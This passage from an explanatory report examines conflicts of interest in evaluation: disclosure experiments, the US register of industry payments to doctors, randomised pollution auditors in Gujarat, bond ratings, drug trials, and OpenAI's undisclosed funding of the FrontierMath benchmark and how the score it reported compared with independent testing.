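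The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) ran experiments with real money at stake and found that disclosure could reduce bias as well as increase it. Disclosure reminds advisers of what they think their setting expects of them, so it improves advice where the norm is to put clients first and worsens it where the norm is self-interest. Students playing a guessing game for money have no clear duty to their partner, so the coin-jar result may overstate the harm disclosure does in professions with strong norms.

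Daylian Cain remains sceptical of the more hopeful experiments. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They say that even disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. The experiments on private valuations support this claim, because readers will struggle to spot a bias that the evaluator can't see.

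Still, Cain warned in his dissertation against concluding that disclosure is generally counterproductive. He expected disclosure to help experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors, who know how much to discount the advice they get. A regulator that reads dozens of reports from the same testing company, and later learns how the products performed, could work out a sensible discount, but someone buying one house can't. The people who review disclosures also need to be independent, since an experiment by Bruton and Sacco suggests that their own interests, or their institution's, can sway their assessments.

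Some field evidence fits the idea that disclosure discourages people from taking on conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein point to Washington, D.C., where drug companies had to disclose their marketing costs. That spending, which included gifts to doctors, trended downwards from 2007 to 2010. Nobody knows whether doctors turned the money down or companies stopped offering it, and a trend in one city could have other causes.

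## The US register of payments to doctors and what disclosure does to readers

Since 2014 Americans have been able to look up how much drug and device companies pay their doctors. The public register, Open Payments, lists each payment with the company's name, the amount and the purpose. Congress ordered it in the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010. Supporters hoped it would help patients judge their doctors' advice and lead some doctors to turn the money down.

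The FDA's forms and PwC's declarations relied on people to report their own interests. Open Payments gets its data from companies instead, so a payment isn't left out because a doctor forgot it. This makes the register useful for testing how complete other declarations are.

### From sandwiches to research grants

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main federal health insurance programmes, publishes the register. According to CMS's *Reporting Entities*, a company must report if those programmes pay for at least one of its prescription drugs or at least one of its devices that require FDA review before sale. The company reports research payments, general payments such as consulting fees and meals, and any stakes that doctors or their close relatives hold in it.

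The reporting threshold is very low. For 2026, companies can leave out a payment of less than $13.82 unless their payments to that person total more than $138.13 over the year, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. A doctor who accepts ten $13 lunches from a company would stay out of the register, but an eleventh would bring the total to $143, and the company would have to report all eleven.

According to CMS's *Data Overview*, 1,833 companies reported 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion for 2025. Research accounted for $9.50 billion, general payments for $3.92 billion and ownership stakes for $1.25 billion. The recipients included 667,898 doctors, 362,261 other practitioners and 1,327 teaching hospitals.

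The register also has gaps. Companies can ask CMS to delay publishing some research and development payments for up to four years. The Act exempts publicly traded shares, so the register would omit a doctor's $200,000 of Pfizer stock but include a $20 lunch from the company. CMS does not mediate disputes, so a doctor who thinks a record is wrong has to take it up with the company, according to *Review Open Payments Data Attributed to You by May 15th* (2026), a notice from Michigan's medical society (MSMS).

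### What authors leave out

Medical journals depend on authors to declare their own conflicts. More than 5,400 journals use a standard form that asks about support for the work and about relevant financial ties over the previous 36 months. The form is broader than the register in some ways, because it covers authors who aren't doctors or don't work in the United States, as well as shares in listed companies and patents. But authors have to remember their financial ties and decide which ones are relevant.

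Several teams have compared authors' declarations with the payments that companies reported.

| Authors | Authors with payments | Of these, declared nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Presentations to SAGES, a society of American surgeons, 2023 and 2024 | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease | 116 | 15 (13%) |

The rates vary so much partly because the teams counted different things. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* counted anyone who had received more than $100 over three years, and 54 of the 121 authors who had not declared their payments had received no more than $1,000. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars*, the bowel disease study, counted only relevant payments. Even there, another 12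 authors had declared some payments but not others.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* reports that 88% of authors at the surgeons' meeting disclosed appropriately, but most of those authors had no significant payments to disclose. Half of the 165 authors who had significant payments declared nothing.

Some undeclared payments were large. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* found 37 authors who had failed to declare significant payments, which averaged $93,056. Authors who did declare theirs had received $116,447 on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

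An undeclared payment isn't always a breach of the rules. An author may reasonably think that a fee for advice on a different product is irrelevant to the paper, and companies make mistakes in their reports. The register can also miss real ties. In pelvic mesh studies, five authors declared conflicts for which it listed no payments.

Even so, the register has a big advantage over declarations because anyone with an internet connection can use it to check payments to an American doctor. PwC had to collect its partners' private financial records to check their declarations.

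The register also covers people whom nobody asked to declare anything, including some journal editors. Journals rarely hold their own editors to the standard they set for authors, according to Haque, Minhajuddin and colleagues (2018) in *Conflicts of interest of editors of medical journals*. They looked up 703 editors at 60 influential American journals and found that 320 had received general payments, which totalled $8.1 million and averaged about $25,000 each. *Health Care Industry Payments to Editorial Board Members of Major Neurosurgery Journals* (Harlianto and Harlianto, 2024) found payments to 342 of 634 board members between 2017 and 2022.

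### Did publication change the payments or the prescriptions?

It is hard to tell whether publication reduced payments, because most companies have no comparable figures from before the Act. Makers of hip and knee implants are an exception, because a 2007 settlement with the Department of Justice had already made them publish what they paid orthopaedic surgeons. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used these disclosures to study what happened when the national law took effect. Surgeons received more general payments, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. Research payments showed no differential change.

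The researchers took this to mean that transparency may be reducing undue influence without harming research. That is plausible, but the extra meals may partly reflect more thorough record-keeping, and many small gifts may influence a surgeon at least as much as a few larger ones.

Publication has not stopped the payments. General payments rose 18%, from $3.33 billion in 2024 (CMS, 2025) to $3.92 billion in 2025. They might have risen faster without the register, but national totals can't show whether they would have.

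Research on prescribing has mostly examined the payments, not their publication. Doctors who receive general payments from a company are more likely to prescribe its drugs, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026). This may be because companies court doctors who already like their products, as with the FDA's advisers. Comparing paid and unpaid doctors also does little to show whether either group prescribed differently once patients could look them up. Aaron Mitchell, a cancer doctor who has studied industry payments, suggested to The Hospitalist that publication might lead to the moral licensing that the coin-jar researchers proposed, but he had no data on prescribing before and after disclosure.

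### Less trust in doctors who took nothing

In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) studied patients' reactions by surveying a national sample of adults in September 2014, just before the first data came out, and again two years later. They analyzed responses from the 1,388 people who named the same doctor both times.

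Trust in doctors might have changed over those two years for other reasons, so the researchers used residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont as a comparison group. Those three states had published company payments before the national register opened. The researchers subtracted the change in trust there from the change in the other 47 states.

Respondents rated their trust on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust in their own doctor started at 20.5 and fell by 0.56 points, or 2.7%, relative to the comparison states (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.79). Trust in the medical profession started lower, at about 15.4, and fell by 0.35 points.

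Only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received payments, so very few can have lost trust because of something they had looked up. Kanter and colleagues suspected that the loss of trust came from news coverage, which focused on a minority of doctors who received very large payments. The median doctor in the 2015 data received $201 that year.

Roughly 35% of patients see a doctor who takes no industry money. Since hardly any patients knew whether their own doctor did, the researchers concluded that accurate publicity about payments to some doctors had damaged trust in doctors who had taken nothing. This is an inference, because they did not measure trust in paid and unpaid doctors separately, but it is hard to see how patients could have exempted unpaid doctors from their distrust without knowing who they were.

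The few patients who knew that their doctor had received no industry payments trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than patients who didn't know either way. This could mean that knowing about the lack of payments is reassuring, or that trusting patients are quicker to believe their doctor received none. Kanter and colleagues suggested that doctors without industry ties could advertise this.

The decline is small, and the uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval suggests. The comparison group had only 144 people in three states, so a local event that raised trust in Massachusetts could account for part of the gap. The estimate for the Northeast alone was similar, at 0.44 points, but not statistically significant.

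### Two trials with expert readers

Patients have little besides a doctor's manner and reputation to judge by. Experts can also read the research, so they might use a disclosure more carefully. Two randomised trials tested this, and their results differed.

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) wrote abstracts of clinical trials for three imaginary drugs. Each of 269 American specialists in internal medicine read three abstracts. The researchers randomly varied the trial's rigor (low, medium or high) and the funding disclosure (none, the National Institutes of Health or a large drug company).

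The doctors were good at recognising rigour, and had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. But their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high after an industry-funded trial as after an otherwise identical one funded by the NIH. For example, if 60% of doctors would prescribe the drug after the NIH trial, about 43% would after the industry trial.

Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (*Can disclosure hurt the translation of research?*, 2012) that doctors downgraded high-quality and low-quality industry-funded studies by similar amounts. This worried the research team, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding (Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

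John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran their trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, a computer selected which reviewers would receive the authors' conflict declarations by email after agreeing to review a paper. Each paper in the main analysis had at least one reviewer who saw the declarations and at least one who did not. The reviewers didn't know who the authors were.

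Reviewers who saw the declarations gave papers an average score of 2.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.70 from those who didn't. For the 319 papers whose authors declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so if anything, disclosure was associated with a slightly higher score. The confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.26. The journal's editors had said it would take a difference of about 0.4 to change their decision on a paper.

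Of the reviewers who got the declarations and answered a follow-up survey, 78% remembered them, so most had not missed the email. Most reviewers also agreed that the information was sufficient for an objective evaluation and that they knew what effect, if any, it should have. But 81% of those asked said it had not affected their written review at all.

### Why the answers differ

John and colleagues argued that studies like Kesselheim's exaggerate the effect. A doctor who reads three short abstracts in a row, each with a different funder, can easily guess what the researchers are studying and knows that distrust of drug companies is the respectable answer. A reviewer reads one long manuscript and receives the declaration separately, among other emails.

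Trials elsewhere give this argument some support. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no significant effect from adding funding or conflict-of-interest disclosures to abstracts of real trials read by general practitioners. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists were wary of the drug industry in general, but disclosing industry funding did not change how credible they found a trial of a fictitious drug.

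The two trials also involved very different disclosed interests. Kesselheim's industry abstracts named a drug company and disclosed the lead author's financial involvement with it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. At the *Annals*, only 115 of the 525 papers with declared conflicts (22%) reported commercial funding, while 140 reported government funding, which a reviewer is probably right to ignore.

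This can't explain the whole difference. For the papers with commercial funding, disclosure changed the average score by 0.03 points, with an interval from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.30. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall, but a fall of 0.4 looks unlikely.

The reviewers also had the full paper, which probably matters a great deal, because someone who can read the methods and check the tables has less need to use the funder's name as a clue to quality. The doctors in Kesselheim's study had to decide from one paragraph whether they would prescribe a drug.

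Outside experiments, some expert readers do seem to discount research with disclosed conflicts. Leuz and colleagues (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied authors who began disclosing a conflict because a journal had changed its policy. Citations to an article that the same author had already published then fell, even though the article hadn't changed. The researchers also found that experts were less likely to recommend papers with disclosed conflicts to family doctors. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, put the reduction at 7% to 16.5%.

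### How much should a reader discount?

Kesselheim's doctors may have been judging fairly. Readers can assess the methods a paper reports, but they can't see whether the company withheld data, left unfavourable trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, points out that marking down industry trials is rational if these problems are more common in them, though it is hard to know by how much.

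Barrios and colleagues pooled reviews from medical journals and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant results that favoured the sponsor. The gap was much wider in observational studies than in randomised trials, which give researchers less freedom in choosing their comparisons. A reader who discounts both kinds of study equally is therefore probably too sceptical of the randomised trials and not sceptical enough of the observational studies.

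Discounting all industry trials equally loses a lot of useful information when most of them are sound. Suppose eight out of ten industry trials are reliable, and a reader gives all ten half the usual weight. She loses half of what she could have learned from the eight good trials and still gives half weight to the two bad ones. If she ignores the disclosures, she learns everything from the eight but is fully misled by the two.

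In their main study, Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and 1,500 members of the American public. People read about a research finding, said how far they believed it and then learned of a conflict, which lowered their trust by 28% on average. The exact percentage depends on the researchers' choice to count "somewhat" as a 20% change and "seriously" as 50%.

They also estimated that a paper with a conflict was worth 39% less to readers than an identical paper without one. This is more than the 28% fall in value when readers learn of a conflict, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts. In a simplified version of their argument, a paper known to have no conflict is worth 100 and one with a conflict is worth 61. If readers expect 39% of papers to have conflicts, which happens to be the share the researchers found in a leading economics journal, they will value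 a paper at about 85 before they know whether it has one. Learning of a conflict then lowers its value from 85 to 61, a fall of 28%.

The same arithmetic helps to explain Kanter's result. An author with no conflicts loses 15 points as long as readers can't tell her apart from authors who have them, and the loss grows if the news makes conflicts seem more common. Saying "no conflicts" recovers those points only if readers believe it. In the survey, just 2% of the economists thought their colleagues disclosed conflicts appropriately.

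The size of a payment had surprisingly little effect on trust among people in the survey. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. Barrios and colleagues thought this was consistent with people believing that researchers fool themselves more than they sell their results. But each person saw only one amount, and the size of a payment is hard to judge without another to compare it with.

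Control over the work mattered much more. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. Disclosing who controlled the data and who could block publication may therefore help readers more than disclosing only sums of money. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline on reporting randomised trials, partly addresses this by recommending that authors report their conflicts and any steps taken to stop those conflicts from influencing the trial.

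Journals could also tell reviewers how to respond to a declaration. Reviewers at the *Annals* had no guidance on whether a serious conflict called for a lower score, a closer look at the methods or nothing. John and colleagues suggested that editors could send papers with serious conflicts to an extra reviewer or a specialist in research methods, who might find out whether the work was unsound.

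## Factory auditors in Gujarat and the question of who pays

An evaluator who owns no shares can still have a financial stake in her findings if the party she judges also chooses and pays her. Suppose a testing firm earns $40,000 a year from one client, and an unfavorable report would raise the chance of losing that client by 25 percentage points. An honest unfavorable report would then cost the firm an expected $10,000 of next year's income. The usual remedies don't help much, because the firm has no shares to sell, recusal would mean giving up the business, and disclosure would give readers no new information.

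The audited party normally pays the auditor in company accounting, credit rating and many kinds of product certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They tested an alternative on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

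### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court ordered independent audits of polluting plants. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

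Plants hired and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings, even though the written rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off an auditor for filing a false report. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

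### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, during 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
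- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then measure how honest the auditors were under each system.

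The clearest evidence of cheating came from readings of soot and dust in boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings.

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the repeat readings did not. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, which would be an innocent explanation, both sets would have bunched there. The repeat readings also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

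| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and it did so without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system.

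The same firms switched easily, which suggests they knew their other reports were wrong. Rechecks and bonuses may do less to correct evaluators who believe their own biased judgments, like the agents in Moore's valuation experiments, especially if nobody can measure the right answer ten days later.

### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction was due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those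 readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when they were less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit, so more accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the Board was prepared to act on them.

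The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per plant and yields $7,300 in benefits. The benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. There were too few plants to test each change separately.

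The bonuses are a partial exception, since they began a year later. When they started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but not under the old one. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more honest, but the researchers didn't assign them at random, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Tentative evidence suggests that rechecks matter too. Audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that checks could also happen there.

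Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If auditors had received more money without checks, they could have kept it and carried on as before. Central payment would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor, and rechecks would be weaker if being lenient still brought in business. Random assignment would also fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The study is therefore good evidence that the package works, but weak evidence that central payment would work alone.

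### Bond ratings when the payer changed

Credit-rating agencies come closer to a test in which only the payer changed. They judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and they used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. Once S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The average increase was a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

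However, higher ratings aren't necessarily worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. Bonsall argued that a contract with the issuer should give the agency better access to private information. Both studies could be right, since an agency may learn more from its clients and still flatter the most valuable ones. Flattery seems to better explain why ratings rose only where the most money was at stake.

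Charging investors doesn't remove the conflict either. An investor who already owns a bond wants it to be rated highly, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the paying client's position. Scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduced this bias.

### Analysts who join the firms they rated

An agency's analysts may also hope for a job at a company they rate. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared departing analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. Before leaving, the analysts had inflated their future employers' ratings, but not those of other companies they rated.

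The hope of a better job can also make analysts work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's who rated complex securities between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of them went on to join a prestigious investment bank that sold securities that Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating.

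An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products had about a 12.5% chance of being hired into one of these jobs in a given period, compared with 7% on average. Analysts also became more accurate when their chances of getting such a job improved. Generous ratings did not improve an analyst's job prospects overall, but rating a particular bank's deals generously raised the chance of a job at that bank.

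This helps to explain why studies of other professions disagree. Kempf's 2017 version of *The Job Rating Game* cites evidence that law firms prefer to hire the SEC's tougher lawyers, whereas US patent examiners grant more patents to the firms that later hire them. Studies of all job moves tend to find that the prospect of a job improves evaluators' work, while studies limited to moves to companies the evaluator had dealt with tend to find favouritism.

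A cooling-off period that applied only to companies an analyst had recently rated would target favouritism while preserving most of the incentive to do good work. American law instead requires rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins a company they rated and to review the analyst's past ratings. This review resembles Gujarat's repeat readings, but happens after investors have relied on the rating.

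### Drug trials funded by the manufacturer

Drug companies pay for most trials of their own products, and often run them too. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded by others. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of company-sponsored studies would.

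Standard checks on trial methods did not explain the gap. The company studies did as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

Drugs might do better in trials funded by their manufacturers because companies fund trials of better drugs or choose weaker drugs for comparison. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Overall, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

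Most of this effect came from unfavourable trials that were never published. When Oostrom added data from unpublished trials, the advantage shrank considerably. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, though other reforms happened around the same time.

Gujarat's rechecks would have missed selective publication, because every reading in a published trial can be accurate even when unfavourable trials go unpublished. When the auditee can choose which evaluations the public sees, someone needs to record which evaluations took place, even if a neutral fund pays the evaluator.

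### Why central payment is rare

Companies have reason to resist losing control over who evaluates them, and even milder reforms have been hard to enact. Three former SEC chairmen supported making American companies change their auditors periodically, but the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require it.

There are practical difficulties too. Someone has to collect the money and set fair fees for jobs of different sizes. An auditor assigned to a large company may also need a long time to learn its books, so Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning auditors to such companies for more than a year. Evaluators who get work regardless of their reputation have less reason to do it well unless someone checks it. Lucas (2023) argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the issuers' influence would not be enough to make ratings accurate.

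Central assignment is probably easier when the government is already the customer. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) pointed out that some Indian states commonly used randomly assigned, independent auditors for small public works such as school buildings. He thought Gujarat's old system was so bad that improving on it proved little, but he credited the study with helping to overcome resistance inside the Board. For AI, *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditors or a central fund pay them.

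Gujarat changed its system slowly and only in part. The Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, and the changes took effect only in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Random assignment was still in use in 2020, when the Board issued an order reported in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020).

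The on-site rechecks had still not started by 2019, and Board officials were reading the reports themselves instead. No official gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggested a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, describes the reform as a success without mentioning the missing rechecks. The 80% fall in false reports came from a system with rechecks, so the permanent version may not achieve the same result.

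Other states have found the model hard to copy because they had no court order and no established auditors. In a circular, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) announced that it would pick auditors at random and pay them itself, charging larger plants 25,000 rupees a year. But Odisha's officials told 3ie that they were still following the old national rules, which required plants only to certify their own compliance.

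India's environment ministry issued new national audit rules in August 2025. They bar auditors from any financial interest in the projects they audit, according to Lexplosion's *MoEFCC notifies Environment Audit Rules 2025 to create an enabling ecosystem*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* welcomed the possibility of random assignment but argued that auditors also needed pooled payment and real penalties for false reports to be independent. Nearly one in five posts at the central pollution regulator were vacant in May 2025, which leaves fewer people to check the auditors' work.

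## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare AI models' abilities. Companies quote the scores when they launch a model, so they have an interest in who writes the questions and who can see the answers. OpenAI paid for and owned the questions in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had most of the answers. The public first heard of OpenAI's involvement on the day the company announced a record score.

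### From launch to apology

The research group Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A computer can check each answer, and a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. None of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

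The problems had to be unpublished because an AI model trained on text that includes a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Contributors therefore signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath's problems. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 LessWrong forum post. Its author, an Epoch AI contractor, objected that many of the people working on the problems hadn't known about the connection.

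Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the replies. By 21 January the story had reached the press. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of presenting o3 in a way that made it look closer to human-level AI than it was. Epoch AI published the terms of the deal later that week.

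### What OpenAI owned and what contributors knew

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

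The 50 held-out problems were meant to allow an independent check of OpenAI's score, but they weren't ready when OpenAI announced it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote in January that Epoch was still developing them and had not verified the 25% score, though he personally believed it was legitimate.

Epoch AI had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was funding the benchmark, and had not named the company. Besiroglu at first said the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the source of the money or OpenAI's access. But according to the later clarification, Epoch AI needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly, and could have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

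Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI has published the price of the benchmark. A LessWrong commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million. For comparison, Epoch AI's largest listed donor, Coefficient Giving, gave it $4.1 million in April 2024. If the estimate is about right, OpenAI was a substantial source of income for Epoch AI.

### Which complaints would disclosure have cured?

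Critics complained that the disclosure came too late, that the contract had allowed OpenAI to delay it, and that OpenAI had access to the test.

A disclosure rule could have prevented the delay if it had required contributors to be told of OpenAI's involvement before they wrote any problems. Some commenters thought contributors had meant to help the public track dangerous capabilities and would not have wanted to give a developer a benchmark to optimize for. A rule that applied only at publication would have informed readers in November, after the mathematicians had already written their problems.

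The December acknowledgement also left out details that readers needed to interpret the 25% score. It mentioned OpenAI's "support in creating the benchmark" but not that OpenAI owned the benchmark and had access to it.

A disclosure rule would also have solved most of the problem with the contract. Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. A rule requiring Epoch AI to name its sponsors would have prevented it from signing a contract that let OpenAI decide when it could be named. A small non-profit bargaining with a large company might welcome a rule that limits what it can agree to.

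Disclosure would not have solved the problem of access, because OpenAI would still have had the questions and answers. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and OpenAI has said it did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. Outsiders can't verify either statement.

A company can also benefit from access to the problems without training on them. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each able to solve 30% of problems like these, and tests them all on the same 180 problems. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will be about 36%. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems. But a company that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring version will end up with a score that overstates the model's ability.

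Fifty held-out problems would be too few to detect inflation of this size, since a score of 30% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the problems were hardly held out, because OpenAI would own the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while its competitors would see nothing in advance. To fix this, Epoch AI had to keep both the questions and the solutions from OpenAI.

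### Why 25% became 10%

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently, but Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April 2025, days after o3's release. The model scored about 10%, well below OpenAI's figure, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

There are more ordinary explanations for the gap than OpenAI exploiting its access. The two organisations had tested different models. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released differed from the one it had previewed in December and that users would get less computing power, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The tests also differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the different problem sets may have affected the scores (OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290).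 OpenAI's announcement had also included a second score for o3, of 10% or less.

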